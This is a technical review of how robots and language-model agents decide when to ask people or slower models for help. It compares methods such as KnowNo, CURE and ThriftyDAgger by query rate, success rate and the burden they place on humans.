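*Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) introduced KnowNo, a method that starts from a success target. The user sets the target, say success on 85% of tasks, and the robot asks for help as often as it needs to meet it.

A language model writes four possible next steps. KnowNo adds "an option not listed here" and asks the model which of the five is correct, to get a probability for each. In one example, a person tells the robot to put the bowl in the microwave, but there are two bowls. The model gives the plastic bowl a probability of 0.44 and the metal one 0.41, and no other option gets more than 0.08. KnowNo keeps every option above a cutoff, here 0.21. If exactly one option remains, the robot carries it out. Otherwise, it asks the person to choose. In this example both bowls remain, so the robot asks.

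The cutoff comes from *conformal prediction*, a statistical method for building sets that contain the right answer with a chosen probability:

1. Collect 400 example tasks and label the correct option in each.
2. For each example, calculate 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the correct option.
3. Sort these 400 values. For a target of 85%, take the 341st smallest, since 0.85 × 401 rounds up to 341.
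4. On a new task, keep every option for which 1 minus its probability is no larger than this value.

If the new task comes from the same distribution as the examples, its value is equally likely to take any of the 401 places in the order. The correct option therefore stays in the set with probability at least 341/401, or just over 85%. This holds even if the model's probabilities are badly wrong.

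The 85% is an average over possible sets of examples, and any one set may be unrepresentative. Ren and colleagues therefore adjust the cutoff to be 99% sure of reaching the target with the examples they have. By their formula, guaranteeing 85% with 400 examples means aiming for about 89%, which requires extra queries.

KnowNo also covers tasks with several steps, where a robot's actions affect what it encounters next. It gives each example task a single value, based on the lowest probability the model assigned to the correct option at any step. As long as the set includes the correct option at every step, the robot either takes that option or asks a person, who picks it. The robot therefore stays on the path the examples came from, so the closed-loop problem does not invalidate the cutoff.

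This guarantee holds only if the person always answers correctly, the text fully describes the scene, and the robot can carry out the chosen step. In tests in an office kitchen, KnowNo chose a correct plan on 87% of tasks, but the robot completed only 76%.

Ren and colleagues also prove that KnowNo's sets are as small as possible on average if the model's probabilities are accurate. But a smaller average size can come with more queries. If one task's set has one option and another's has five, the average size is three and the robot asks once. If both sets have two options, the average is two and the robot asks twice.

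### How much help the same success requires

Ren and colleagues compared KnowNo mainly with *Simple Set*, which uses the same probabilities but adds options to its set, most likely first, until their total probability passes a chosen level. They adjusted this level in simulation until Simple Set planned as successfully as KnowNo, then tested both on real robots.

| Test | Method | Correct plans | Query rate |
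|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting toy food | KnowNo | 76% | 58% of steps |
| | Simple Set | 76% | 72% of steps |
| | No help | 41% | 0% |
| Office kitchen | KnowNo | 87% | 67% of tasks |
| | Simple Set | 87% | 81% of tasks |
| | No help | 62% | 0% |

KnowNo needed 14 points less help in both tests. Both methods start from the same probabilities, so the difference comes from how they use them. Simple Set acts without help only if the top option's probability passes a set level. With a cutoff of 0.21, KnowNo acts without help only if the top option reaches 0.21 and the second does not. Suppose one option has a probability of 0.60 and the other four have 0.10 each. KnowNo would act, but Simple Set would ask for help at the 0.76 level used in the kitchen test. The two methods therefore rank tasks differently.

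Another experiment is closer to a comparison of estimators. Ren and colleagues kept the conformal step and a target of 85%, but replaced the probability of each option's letter with that of its full sentence, either raw or adjusted for length. When instructions used unusual names for objects, the robot asked on 18% of tasks with the letter probabilities, 32% with the raw sentence probabilities and 36% with the adjusted ones. When instructions were vague about quantities, the figures were 79%, 100% and 100%.

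Reaching the target is little evidence of a good score, because a method with a poor score can reach it by asking more often. Ren and colleagues saw this when they ran KnowNo on the kitchen tasks with GPT-3.5 instead of PaLM 2, the model used in their main tests. KnowNo still chose a correct plan on 87% of tasks, but the query rate rose from 67% to 86%.

Some methods cannot reach a high target. *Ensemble Set* asks the model each question with 20 different prompts and uses the share of answers for each option as its probability. It needed little help at moderate success rates, but its success rate levelled off because on some tasks none of the 20 answers was correct. Two other baselines ask the model about its uncertainty directly. One asks it to list the plausible options, and the other asks whether it is certain. Neither has a setting for the success rate, so an experimenter can't match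 them to a target.

Matching on success is also less exact than matching on queries, because an experimenter can count queries but can only estimate a success rate from a limited number of trials. The food-sorting test had 50 trials per method, so a measured success rate of 76% has a standard error of about 6 points. In that test, querying on 58% of steps raised the share of correct plans by 35 points. At that ratio, 6 points of success correspond to about 10 points of query rate, which is most of the 14-point difference between the methods.

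### Later tests of robot planners

Yin, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Reliable LLM-based Robot Planning via Combined Uncertainty Estimation*, return to comparing scores over all query rates. They rank tasks by uncertainty, assume that a person solves the most uncertain ones, and plot success against the share of tasks that get help, from 0% to 100%. Their measure is the area under this curve, rescaled like the prediction rejection ratio so that random querying gets 0 and a perfect ranking gets 1.

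On kitchen tasks, KnowNo scored 0.395 and Yin and colleagues' own method, CURE, scored 0.534. On tasks that involve moving blocks and bowls around a table, KnowNo scored 0.351 and CURE scored 0.732. CURE combines a predicted chance of success with estimates of how clear and how familiar the task is. Yin and colleagues chose the weights on the kitchen tasks using the same measure, so CURE's kitchen result is somewhat optimistic. Its larger lead on the table tasks is better evidence, although CURE has to be trained for each set of tasks.

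KnowNo produces a set of options instead of a single number, so Yin and colleagues used the probability of the top option as KnowNo's score. Simple Set uses the same ranking, and KnowNo's own rule did better than Simple Set in the robot tests. The comparison shows that CURE ranks these tasks better than the top probability does, but it does not test the conformal sets.

In *AmbiK*, Ivanova, Bakaeva and colleagues (2025) did test the sets, using 1,000 pairs of kitchen instructions they wrote. One instruction in each pair was clear and the other ambiguous, such as pouring coffee into "a ceramic mug" or "a mug" when there are several. They ran KnowNo and two other conformal methods with a success target of 80% and set the cutoff using 100 examples. With GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, KnowNo never asked for help. With Llama-2-7B, it asked on 58% of the clear instructions and on 56% of those that depended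 on the user's preferences, where a good robot would always ask. A random gate with the same query rate would have separated the two groups about as well.

With GPT-4, KnowNo's sets contained only 9% of the keywords for the intended action on clear instructions and 2% on instructions about preferences, against a target of 80%. Ivanova and colleagues conclude that the models' probabilities measure uncertainty poorly, but poor probabilities alone should make KnowNo query more often, not miss its target. The gap is so large that one of the method's assumptions probably failed. For instance, the model may often have left the correct action out of the options it wrote.

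Differences in how requests are counted may also contribute. In *AmbiK*, the robot asks only if the set has more than one option, while KnowNo also asks when the set is empty. Some of the published figures are also inconsistent. With GPT-3.5, KnowNo reportedly gave the ambiguous instruction a larger set than the clear one in 27% of pairs. By the paper's definitions, the larger set must have had at least two options, so the robot should have asked for help, yet the reported query rate is zero.

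A simpler method, in which the model labels its chosen action "certain" or "uncertain", covered more of the intended keywords in most cases. With GPT-3.5 on clear instructions, it covered 69% of them, against 28% for KnowNo. But it labeled the clear version "certain" and the ambiguous one "uncertain" in only 4% of pairs, so choosing better actions did not make it better at deciding when to ask for help. When Ivanova and colleagues ran KnowNo on its original kitchen tasks, KnowNo succeeded on 79% of them and asked for help on 85%.

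### Which rule suits which question

Equal query rates suit a fixed supply of help, as with the radiologist who can review only 50 scans a day. A success target is more useful when help is available on demand and the system has to meet a standard of reliability. For example, a hospital might require a delivery robot to take the right item 95% of the time and want to know how many calls its staff will get. The results should then include the success rate each method reached, since a method with a large safety margin may use more help than the target requires.

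Fixing a price makes sense when someone can express the costs of queries and failures in the same currency. If a failed delivery costs $200 and a call to an operator costs $50, the price is 0.25, and the user in the worked example should choose A. If the call costs $100, the price is 0.5 and B is better. An average over many prices is harder to interpret, because it helps only a user who doesn't know the price and considers every value in the range equally likely.

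Readers can apply all three rules to a published curve of success against query rate, so the curve is more useful to them than a single winner. The curve is not enough if the cost of a query changes. Danesh and colleagues charge the same price for every expert step, but note that real costs can vary with time and context. A person may not mind one question an hour but object to five in a row, even if the daily total is the same.

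## Queries whose answers do not help: robots and language agents

Both the burden and the benefit of a query can change during a task. The benefit depends on the timing, as in CoinRun, and on the answer, because bad advice can turn a success into a failure. *When to Ask for Help* (Zhang, 2026) studies robots that have a *fast policy*, which chooses every movement, and a slower model that they can consult. A query is one call to the slower model. The study is an unreviewed preprint by a single author. It includes a simulation in which queries always help and tests on a robot benchmark in which they often did harm.

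### What a query is worth

Zhang defines the value of a query in a given state as

value = chance that the fast policy fails × gain from correcting it.

The robot should query when the expected gain in successes exceeds the cost of the call. Suppose the fast policy fails with probability 0.4 in one state and a correction would rescue half of those failures, so a query adds 0.2 expected successes. In another state the policy fails with probability 0.8, but a correction rescues only one failure in ten, so a query adds 0.08. A gate that ranks states by the chance of failure would query in the second state first, although a query helps more in the first.

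This product leaves out the cases where the fast policy would have succeeded, which the accuracy identity from the opening section includes. If corrections also spoil 40% of the successes in the first state, a query there gains 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.20 and loses 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24, for a net value of −0.04.

Zhang accounts for harm by multiplying the value by a coefficient for how well the correction reaches the robot's actions. The coefficient is 1 if the robot carries out the correction exactly, 0 if the correction has no effect, and negative if it makes the actions worse. If the coefficient were a fixed negative number, queries would do the most harm where failure is most likely. But when queries do harm by spoiling successes, they do more of it where failure is unlikely, because there are more successes to spoil. The coefficient therefore has to vary from state to state, which Zhang allows.

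### A simulation in which every query helps

In the simulation, the fast policy's chance of failing varies from step to step, and failures come in bursts. A query always resets the policy to a working state, so only the timing of queries matters. Zhang compared a gate based on an uncertainty estimator with fixed schedules.

| Gate | Query rate (share of steps) | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Every eighth step | 0.127 | 0.736 |
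| Estimator | 0.127 | 0.772 |
| Every fourth step | 0.250 | 0.762 |
| Estimator | 0.247 | 0.825 |
| Every step | 1.000 | 0.921 |

At a query rate of about 0.25, the estimator led by 6.3 points. The lead shrank to 3.6 points at half that rate, although Zhang writes that it grows as the budget gets tighter. The lead also depends on some steps being riskier than others. With the average risk held constant, it was 0.5 points when all steps were equally risky and 5.9 points when a quarter of them were hard.

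Zhang then degraded the estimator in two ways. The first was to add random noise to every score and, at each noise level, use the threshold with a realised rate closest to 0.250. As the standard deviation of the noise rose from 0.05 to 0.90, the estimator's lead over the fixed schedule fell by almost three quarters, from 4.9 points to 1.3. Zhang argues that the gate is insensitive to this kind of noise because the noise preserves the rank correlation between score and difficulty. It does not, because noise drawn separately for each step changes how the steps are ranked.

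The second method replaced the score with a random number on some share of the steps. The lead was 4.1 points with no replacements, 3.4 when 30% of scores were random, and 0.6 when 80% were. When every score was random, the gate did about as well as the fixed schedule.

### A realised rate of 0.172

At the lowest noise level, 0.02, the threshold that came closest to the target query rate gave a realised rate of 0.172, so the estimator made 31% fewer queries than the fixed schedule it was supposed to match. It still performed better than the schedule, and because queries always help in this simulation, an exact match would probably have increased its advantage.

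The direction of the result therefore holds, but its size is not comparable with the leads at other noise levels. In the main test, linear interpolation between the two fixed schedules puts success about 1.6 points lower at a query rate of 0.172 than at 0.250, which is more than the estimator's lead at the highest noise level. Zhang acknowledges that the mismatch in query rates explains why the lead looks smaller at this noise level than at the next one.

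This is probably because nearly noiseless scores cluster around a few values, so a small change in the threshold adds many steps at once. As with tied images, querying at random within the cluster would give the intended rate. The mismatch can also favor the estimator. In the test with equally risky steps, its realised rate was 0.269, and Zhang attributes its remaining lead of 0.5 points to the extra queries.

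### Better timing, worse results

The robot tests used LIBERO, a benchmark of simulated tasks for a robot arm. At each query, the slow model received the current image and wrote a one-sentence subgoal, which replaced the robot's instruction until the next query. One gate queried every 25 steps. The other, a *stall gate*, queried when the robot's hand had moved less than 2 cm in 15 steps.

Zhang used the same random seeds and starting positions for every method, with ten episodes on each of nine tasks. A crash removed a tenth task. The stall gate averaged 10.3 queries per episode, about 13% more than the other gate's 9.1.

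The stall gate made 55% of its queries on the three tasks where the robot succeeded least often, compared with 38% for the fixed schedule. This is expected of a gate that queries when failure is likely. But the robot succeeded in only 43 of 90 episodes with the stall gate, compared with 39 with the fixed schedule and 52 with the fast policy without queries. The stall gate's lead over the fixed schedule could easily be chance, since 19 episodes succeeded only with the stall gate and 15 only with the fixed schedule.

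Zhang also tried rewriting the instruction every 10 steps, every 50 steps, and only after a check on the robot's progress. Across all five versions, the success rate was 43%, against 58% without queries. The versions made between 4.8 and 23.8 slow-model calls per episode, so the pooled 43% is not a matched-rate result. It does suggest that querying more or less often would not have fixed the problem. The robot succeeded in 36 episodes with a query every 50 steps, 39 with one every 25, and 34 with one every 10.

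No individual comparison on these nine tasks remains significant after correction for multiple tests. The evidence of harm is much stronger on a second set of tasks, LIBERO-Goal, where the fast policy succeeded in 48 of 100 episodes on its own and in 6 of 100 with instructions rewritten every 25 steps. In the paired comparison, 43 episodes succeeded only without queries and one succeeded only with them.

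One task in the first set raises doubts about the stall gate's timing too. The fast policy solved 8 of 10 episodes of that task without the gate but 4 of 10 with it, and the gate made 159 queries. Some of those stalls probably happened because a rewritten instruction had already misled the robot. As in CoinRun, each query changes the states that follow, so a gate can appear to find difficult moments that its earlier queries created.

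### One gate with different answers

Zhang also kept the stall gate and changed what the robot did with the slow model's reply.

| Use of the reply | Slow-model calls per episode | Successes in 90 episodes |
|---|---|---|
| No queries | 0 | 52 |
| Rewrite the instruction | 10.3 | 43 |
| Rewrite it, then restore the original at the next stall | 8.0 | 54 |
| Choose among three possible actions | 6.4 | 56 |

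Fifteen episodes failed with plain rewriting but succeeded with the restoring version, and 4 did the reverse. This difference is also not significant after correction. When choosing among three actions, the slow model picked the third on 524 of 573 queries, so it was probably not evaluating them. Shuffling the order of the actions barely changed the number of successes, which was 57.

A result at a matched query rate therefore depends on both the estimator and the answers to its queries. An experimenter who answered queries only with rewritten instructions might conclude that detecting stalls is useless, when the problem is that the rewritten instructions don't help.

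One gate can outperform another at the same query rate because its queries do less harm. Suppose an agent succeeds on 60 of 100 tasks without querying, and that answers never fix a failure but turn half of the queried successes into failures. A good failure detector that queries on 20 tasks might select 16 failures and 4 successes, leaving 58 successes. A random gate with the same query rate would select 12 successes on average, leaving 54. Both do worse than never querying, which leaves all 60.

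It helps to test every gate with every kind of answer and to include a system that never queries. If a reliable expert is available, using its answers in one of these tests shows how well the gates work when the answers are good. The branching method from the retrieval section could also measure the value of a query in individual states.

Zhang's progress check could detect a stalled robot but not whether a new instruction would help it, which shows why a better failure detector may not be enough. Every 25 steps, the slow model judged whether the robot was making progress, and it rewrote the instruction only if it found none. It found no progress in 89% of 798 checks, so most of the rewrites went ahead, and the robot again succeeded in 43 episodes.

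Some queries have no effect because the robot already has the information. In FiS-VLA, another robot system, the fast part acts on an internal signal that the slow part refreshes every few steps. On recorded demonstrations, the average action error was 2.43 with a refresh at every step and 2.31 with one every eighth step, which also cut computing time per step by more than half. The fast part did use the signal, since giving it one from the wrong task increased the error by 11%. But the signal did not become outdated within eight steps, so timing the refreshes better would not have helped. Zhang could not test the effect on task success because the retrained robot failed every live trial for other reasons.

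### Sixteen thousand decisions from one thousand episodes

A robot makes many decisions in each episode, and they are usually similar. A gate that responds to signs of trouble may query throughout one episode and hardly at all in the next. Treating the decisions as independent makes the results look far more precise than they are.

Zhang measures this with the *intraclass correlation* κ, the share of the variation in a gate's decisions that lies between episodes. If episodes contain *T* decisions on average, then

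design effect = 1 + (*T* − 1) × κ,

and the effective sample size is the number of decisions divided by the design effect. With 100 episodes of 20 decisions each, κ = 0 gives an effective sample of 2,000. With κ = 0.5 the design effect is 10.5 and the effective sample is about 190. With κ = 1, every decision within an episode is the same and the effective sample is 100, the number of episodes.

This analysis used data from RoboICL, a robot system controlled by a large language model, not from the LIBERO tests. Zhang took up to 20 decisions from each of 929 recorded episodes, 16,449 in total, and applied a gate that skipped the model call when the predicted risk of failure was low. Decisions from the same episode were strongly correlated (intraclass correlation 0.91 to 0.99), partly because the gate's inputs included running averages that change little from one decision to the next. The 16,449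 decisions therefore carried about as much information as 1,000 independent ones.

The gate skipped about 39% of calls. Treating the decisions as independent gives a margin of error of 0.7 percentage points, but the design effect raises it to 3.0. Resampling whole episodes gives 2.9. Two gates with the same realised rate in one test could therefore differ by several points on new episodes. The paired bootstrap from the image tests can be used to compare two gates if it resamples whole episodes instead of single inputs.

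Episodes can also be clustered. The 90 LIBERO episodes came from only nine tasks, and the fast policy without queries beat the fixed schedule by 13 episodes. Six of those 13 came from a single task. A test that treats episodes as independent can support a conclusion about these nine tasks, but it provides much weaker evidence about new ones.

### A learned selector that did worse than never asking

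In *Controlled Acquisition and Abstention in Three-Channel Score Conflicts*, Geng (2026) matches query rates exactly in a synthetic test. Each example has three numerical scores, standing for audio, video and text, and their signs indicate which of two answers is right. Some of the scores are corrupted. The system sees two scores and can use a query to see the third. It then adds the scores it has and answers according to the sign of the sum, or abstains if the sum is close to zero.

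A right decision earns 1 point and a wrong one loses 1. Each query subtracts 0.10, and abstaining on an example that should have been answered subtracts an extra 0.20. The learned selector uses the first two scores to estimate how much the third will improve the result. A simpler gate queries the examples whose first two scores sum closest to zero. Geng ran every gate on the same number of examples, with 83 random seeds. The table gives the average points per example. Never querying averages −0.046.

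| Query rate (share of examples) | Learned selector | Sum closest to zero | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | −0.032 | −0.030 | −0.057 |
| 25% | −0.042 | −0.030 | −0.072 |
| 50% | −0.125 | −0.008 | −0.099 |
| 63.7% | −0.195 | −0.095 | −0.115 |

At query rates of 10% and 25%, the learned selector beat both random querying and never querying, but at 50% it did worse than both. An experimenter who tested only one rate could conclude either that the selector works or that it is harmful. The simpler gate beat the selector at every rate.

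The value per query explains the change. Before subtracting the cost of querying, the learned selector's queries added an average of 0.24 points each at the 10% rate and 0.12 at 25%, but lost 0.06 each at 50%. The extra queries made when the rate rose from 25% to 50% must therefore have lost an average of about 0.23 points each, even before their cost. One plausible reason is that the selector was trained on some kinds of corruption and tested on others.

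These losses are visible because each gate is forced to use its full budget. In practice, a budget is usually a maximum, so someone using the learned selector could stop at 10%. But they would need to know that its later queries do harm, and the selector's own estimates ranked those queries as the next most useful.

The comparison also depends on which outcome is measured. At the 50% rate, the learned selector was right on 49.2% of the examples that had a correct answer, against 48.3% for the simpler gate, but scored far fewer points. This accuracy measure leaves out the examples on which the system should abstain, and counts an abstention on the others as a wrong answer.

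Geng also tested a small set of real meeting recordings, where adding a useful source could still make the system worse. A classifier using only text was right 76% of the time. A classifier using audio and video was right 45% of the time, and adding text lowered this to 36%. Because the combined classifier used the informative text badly, a gate that queries for text would look poor here even if its queries were well timed.

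In another test, on emotional speech, a gate requested video for 99.4% of 1,244 clips and beat a random gate with the same query rate by 0.04 percentage points. This comparison could hardly have shown a difference, however good or bad the gate was, because the gate declined video for only eight clips.

### Extra search and mistargeted gates

A game-playing agent can sometimes get help by searching ahead. *Branch-and-Commit for Frozen RL Agents* (Admoni, Ziser and colleagues, 2026) studies agents in games that can be copied and resumed. Each query copies the game seven times and plays each copy forward, usually for 20 steps. The agent then continues from the end of the copy that a scoring rule ranks highest.

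On Craftax, a survival game, the agent scored 32.09 on average without search and 36.21 with periodic search and a good scoring rule. When it made the same queries at the same times but continued from a randomly chosen copy, it scored 32.00, so the queries alone did not help. Much of the benefit came from luck in the game. All seven copies began with the same action at 85% of the queries, and the agent mainly kept the copy in which random events had gone well, which a robot in the physical world could not do.

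Admoni and colleagues then trained a gate to predict where the copies would differ most, since search can't help if they all turn out alike. In a new test, the gate scored 35.17 with 3.34 queries per game, while periodic search scored 36.54 with 7. The gate kept 69% of the gain with 48% of the queries. The two methods were not compared at the same query rate, but if each periodic query contributed equally, periodic search with 3.34 queries would score about 34.2, roughly one point below the gate. That advantage is uncertain, because the confidence interval for the ratio of the gate's gain per query to that of periodic search runs from 0.90 to 2.28, which includes 1.

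An offline control kept the number of queries the same but shuffled the gate's scores among the decisions within each game, which broke the link between score and state. The 30% of decisions with the highest real scores contained 68% of the total difference between copies. With shuffled scores, the share fell to about 30%, as expected from random choice. The gate therefore finds states where the copies differ, but this control did not measure the effect on the final score.

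A stronger control would be a mistargeted gate, which makes the same number of queries but where the score is lowest. In Craftax, the 70% of decisions with the lowest scores contained 32% of the difference between copies. If the difference keeps falling with the score, the lowest 30% would contain at most about 14%. Comparing game results under the real and mistargeted gates would therefore test queries in two widely separated sets of states. If the agent did about equally well with both, the gain would depend little on where it searches. If it did better with the mistargeted gate, the score might rank decisions in the wrong order, as Llama's stated confidence did on the household tasks.

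Neither control would make the results general. In Asterix, another game, the useful states were spread more evenly, and the difference between copies was only 1.14 times as large at the states the gate chose as at randomly chosen states. Every gate that Admoni and colleagues tested there did worse than periodic search that used a similar amount of computation or less.

### The same number of questions

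A language model that asks a person for information also has to choose what to ask, so two models can ask equally often and get very different information. *Clarify-Then-Search* (Huang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compares what models learn when the number of questions is fixed at one, two or three.

The benchmark has 518 requests based on real Baidu search queries, with some details removed. For example, a model might receive "best universities for AI" when the full request was about master's courses in Europe. The model's questions go to a simulated user, which answers from the full request or replies "unknown" if the answer isn't there. A separate model rewrites the request using only these answers. The same search agent then handles every rewritten request, and the score measures how much of a stored set of facts the agent recovers.

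Every model did better with one question than with none, and scores generally rose with more questions. GPT-5.2 was best with one question, but ERNIE-4.5-Turbo-128K was best with three. A model may be good at choosing one important question but poor at finding two more that add something new. Many models also asked too often about the region of interest. The full request often did not specify one, so the answer was "unknown", but the question still counted toward the budget.

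*Ask Now, Use Later* (Wu, Zou and colleagues, 2026) separates when an agent asks from what it asks in a different way. Its agents help simulated users with everyday tasks and can ask about preferences, such as whether the user avoids crowded events, that will matter only later, when the agents must act without being able to ask. One version of the test fixes when the agent asks but lets it choose the question, to distinguish agents that do not ask from agents that ask the wrong things.

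Wu and colleagues tested eight language models. Giving a model the relevant preference raised its accuracy on the later tasks by 62 to 77 percentage points, while prompting it to ask recovered at most 15.5% of that gain. They conclude that the main difficulty is obtaining the preferences, not applying them. Their measures include the number of questions about lasting preferences per session and the share of those questions that uncover a relevant preference. That share can distinguish agents that ask equally often.

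Fixing the number of questions in this way compares the questions. To compare gates instead, one could write a single question for each input in advance and use it whenever any gate triggers a query. If each gate has its own method of writing questions, one gate may score higher at the same query rate because its questions are better.

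## Robots that learn from the help they request

In most of the tests so far, an answer affected one task and left the agent unchanged. A robot can also record what the expert did and train on it, as the web agent's student model did with its teacher's demonstrations. A query then adds training examples and may also rescue the current attempt, but it can provide one benefit without much of the other. If a gripper jams in a way that happens once in a thousand attempts, the expert saves the attempt by taking over, but the robot learns little that it will use again.

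*Imitation learning* means training a robot to copy an expert's actions. In its simplest form, *behavior cloning*, the robot learns only from demonstrations recorded beforehand. A small mistake can then take it into states that no demonstration covers, where it makes more mistakes. DAgger, an algorithm from 2011, instead collects the expert's actions in states that the robot itself reaches. In a later version, HG-DAgger, a person watches the robot and takes over when necessary, which requires constant attention. SafeDAgger and LazyDAgger let the robot decide when to hand over control, which it does when it predicts that its next action would be far from the expert's.

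Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues (2021), in *ThriftyDAgger*, argue that this gap is a poor guide because a large gap may be harmless while the arm moves through open space, and a small one may ruin a grasp. Their algorithm uses two other scores and lets the user set a budget for human interventions. Each query is a request for a person to take control and can lead to one expert action or fifty, so equal numbers of queries do not mean equal amounts of help.

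### How ThriftyDAgger decides

The novelty score comes from five networks, each trained on a different resample of the expert's data. In every state, each network outputs an action, a list of numbers such as movements and rotations. The score is the variance of each number across the five actions, averaged over the list. It tends to be high in states unlike those in the data, where training has not pushed the networks toward the same action.

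The risk score covers states that are familiar but difficult, such as the moment when a ring has to slide over a peg. Another network estimates the chance that the robot will finish the task if it continues on its own, and risk is 1 minus that estimate. The network learns from recorded steps. Its training target is 1 in states where the task is complete and, in all other states, 0.9999 times its own estimate for the next state. High estimates therefore spread backward from the goal to the states that usually lead there.

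Control passes to the person if

novelty > *d* or risk > *r*.

It returns to the robot if

gap between the person's action and the robot's < *d*′ and risk < *r*′.

While the person is in control, the gap is known exactly, so the robot doesn't have to predict it. The robot takes over again only when the gap falls below *r*′, which is lower than *r*. This makes interventions longer and less frequent.

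The user sets only the budget α, the share of time steps on which the robot should request an intervention. After each attempt, the algorithm resets *d* and *r* so that a share α of the states the robot has visited exceeds each threshold. It sets *r*′ to the median risk, and *d*′ to the average gap on the states where the person was in control. With α = 1% and 2,000 visited states, 20 states exceed the novelty threshold and 20 exceed the risk threshold. If no state exceeds both, 40 states (2%) would trigger a request. But several risky states in a row trigger only one request, because the person is already in control after the first.

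In the main simulation, with the budget α set at 1%, Hoque and colleagues report switching rates of 1.15% for novelty and 0.79% for risk. Each rate is close to the budget, but their sum is almost 2%. The training run had 84 interventions, equal to 0.8% of all steps or 1.4% of the steps under robot control. Because the budget sets the share of states that count as risky rather than a fixed level of risk, a very unreliable robot asks about little more than its riskiest 1% of states, roughly as many as a reliable one.

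### Four times as many expert actions

In the main simulation, a robot arm must pick up a ring and thread it over a cylinder. Every interactive method started from the same 30 demonstrations and then ran for 10,000 steps, with at most 175 steps per attempt. Afterwards the trained robot made 100 attempts without help.

Only ThriftyDAgger had a budget. For SafeDAgger, Hoque and colleagues used the threshold recommended in its original paper, which marks about 20% of states as unsafe. For LazyDAgger, they tuned the thresholds to balance performance against the burden on the person. With HG-DAgger, the person decided when to intervene. The table gives totals for the whole training run, and the count of expert steps excludes the original demonstrations.

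| Method | Interventions | Expert steps | Steps per intervention | Successes alone, of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeDAgger | 334 | 1,540 | 5 | 24 |
| LazyDAgger | 82 | 996 | 12 | 48 |
| HG-DAgger | 124 | 1,705 | 14 | 57 |
| ThriftyDAgger, novelty only | 87 | 936 | 11 | 49 |
| ThriftyDAgger, risk only | 60 | 2,555 | 43 | 49 |
| ThriftyDAgger | 84 | 4,153 | 49 | 73 |

By chance, ThriftyDAgger and LazyDAgger made almost the same number of queries. ThriftyDAgger's robot did much better, but it also had four times as many new expert actions to learn from. Hoque and colleagues acknowledge the longer interventions and argue that the number of interventions matters more when switching control is a burden. The result can't show whether ThriftyDAgger did better because it asked at better moments or because it kept the person in control for longer. More data alone does not guarantee success, since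 the version of ThriftyDAgger that used only the risk score had 2.7 times as many expert steps as the version that used only novelty and did no better.

The main results give a different impression of the query counts, with an average of 0.88 interventions per attempt for ThriftyDAgger and 1.46 for LazyDAgger. These averages include only successful attempts, because failures that run to the time limit would distort them. But this leaves out interventions in failed attempts, and LazyDAgger failed in 30 of its 67 training attempts. On a second task, stacking blocks, ThriftyDAgger again had fewer interventions per successful attempt (1.33 against 1.81) but many more in total (153 against 85). It succeeded in 52 of 100 attempts on that task, compared with 40 for LazyDAgger and 56 for HG-DAgger.

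Hoque and colleagues also tested a physical surgical robot, which had to route a cable around four pegs using camera images. After 25 demonstrations and 1,500 further steps, the robot trained with ThriftyDAgger succeeded in 12 of 15 attempts and the one trained with HG-DAgger in 10. Behavior cloning, which had only the demonstrations, never succeeded. The two interactive methods used fairly similar amounts of expert help, with 27 interventions and 347 expert steps for ThriftyDAgger and 31 interventions and 301 expert steps for HG-DAgger. A difference of two successes in 15 could easily be chance, and the test included no other method in which the robot decides when to ask.

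### Ten people and three robots

In the user study, each of ten participants supervised three simulated robots doing the ring task. When no robot needed help, they played a card game that involves finding matching pairs. A chime told them to stop and take over. With HG-DAgger, they had no card game and watched all three robots. Each participant used all four methods in random order, for 350 time steps each. These are the averages:

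| Method | Interventions | Expert steps | Minutes in control | Tasks completed | Card pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeDAgger | 22.1 | 234 | 7.5 | 3.0 | 17.7 |
| LazyDAgger | 10.0 | 220 | 6.9 | 5.1 | 20.9 |
| HG-DAgger | 10.6 | 198 | 8.9 | 5.1 | – |
| ThriftyDAgger | 7.9 | 179 | 6.1 | 9.2 | 33.0 |

This is better evidence for ThriftyDAgger than the simulation was, because the robots completed more tasks with less help on every measure. The robots also spent less time waiting for a person. In a questionnaire, participants reported less mental load and frustration with ThriftyDAgger and LazyDAgger than with the other two methods. Some complained that SafeDAgger's robots kept asking for help in very similar states.

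The study compares complete systems, including the rules for returning control. It doesn't show how the methods would compare at equal budgets, since SafeDAgger and LazyDAgger might have done better with other thresholds. The study measured waiting time in simulation steps, not seconds, so this measure may leave out the time a participant took to react to the chime.

Ten people are also too few to show how the value of help depends on skill. In *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help*, Jiang, Paris and colleagues (2026) varied the user's expertise in simulation before running a physical user study. Their robot learns when to ask by using records of how helpful past interventions were and how much progress it made alone. They report fewer unnecessary alerts and better support for novices, with no loss of performance for experts.

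### Interruptions, steps and minutes

Suppose two methods each use 200 expert steps in a run of 1,000. One asks for help 5 times, for 40 steps each time, and the other asks 50 times, for 4 steps each time. A step takes 2 seconds, as it did on average with ThriftyDAgger in the user study, and each interruption adds 20 seconds for the person to turn to the robot and back.

| | Long interventions | Short interventions |
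|---|---|---|
| Expert steps | 200 | 200 |
| Interventions | 5 | 50 |
| Switches of control (both directions) | 10 | 100 |
| Minutes of the person's time | 8.3 | 23.3 |

When both methods collect the same number of expert steps, the second takes almost three times as much of the person's time. If each method were instead allowed five interventions, the second would collect only 20 expert steps, a tenth of the first method's training data.

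Hoque and colleagues combine interventions and steps in one formula:

burden = interventions × (*L* + average expert steps per intervention),

where *L* is the time lost in switching to the robot and back, measured in steps. For the ring task, ThriftyDAgger's burden is 84*L* + 4,153 and SafeDAgger's is 334*L* + 1,540, so ThriftyDAgger's is lower when switching costs more than about 10 steps. LazyDAgger's burden is 82*L* + 996, which is lower than ThriftyDAgger's at any *L*. ThriftyDAgger bought its extra successes with extra help, and the formula can't show whether they were worth it.

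Methods that use similar numbers of expert steps can also take different amounts of a person's time. In the user study, HG-DAgger used only about 10% more expert steps than ThriftyDAgger, but participants had to watch the robots for the full 13 minutes, whereas with ThriftyDAgger they spent 6 minutes controlling them. Part of that gap arose because showing all three robots slowed the simulation. The number of interventions can also overstate how often someone is interrupted. When several robots were waiting, participants helped them one after another before returning to the cards, so three interventions could be a single interruption.

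*Reward-DAgger* (Li, Korkmaz and Bıyık, 2026) uses a measure called *return on human effort*, which is the success rate of the robot and expert working together, divided by 1 plus the share of attempts in which the expert intervenes. A team that succeeds 90% of the time with help in half of its attempts scores 0.9/1.5 = 0.60, the same as a robot that succeeds 60% of the time and never asks for help. The measure doesn't account for how long interventions last, so one of ten seconds counts the same as one of ten minutes.

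### Different queries produce different robots

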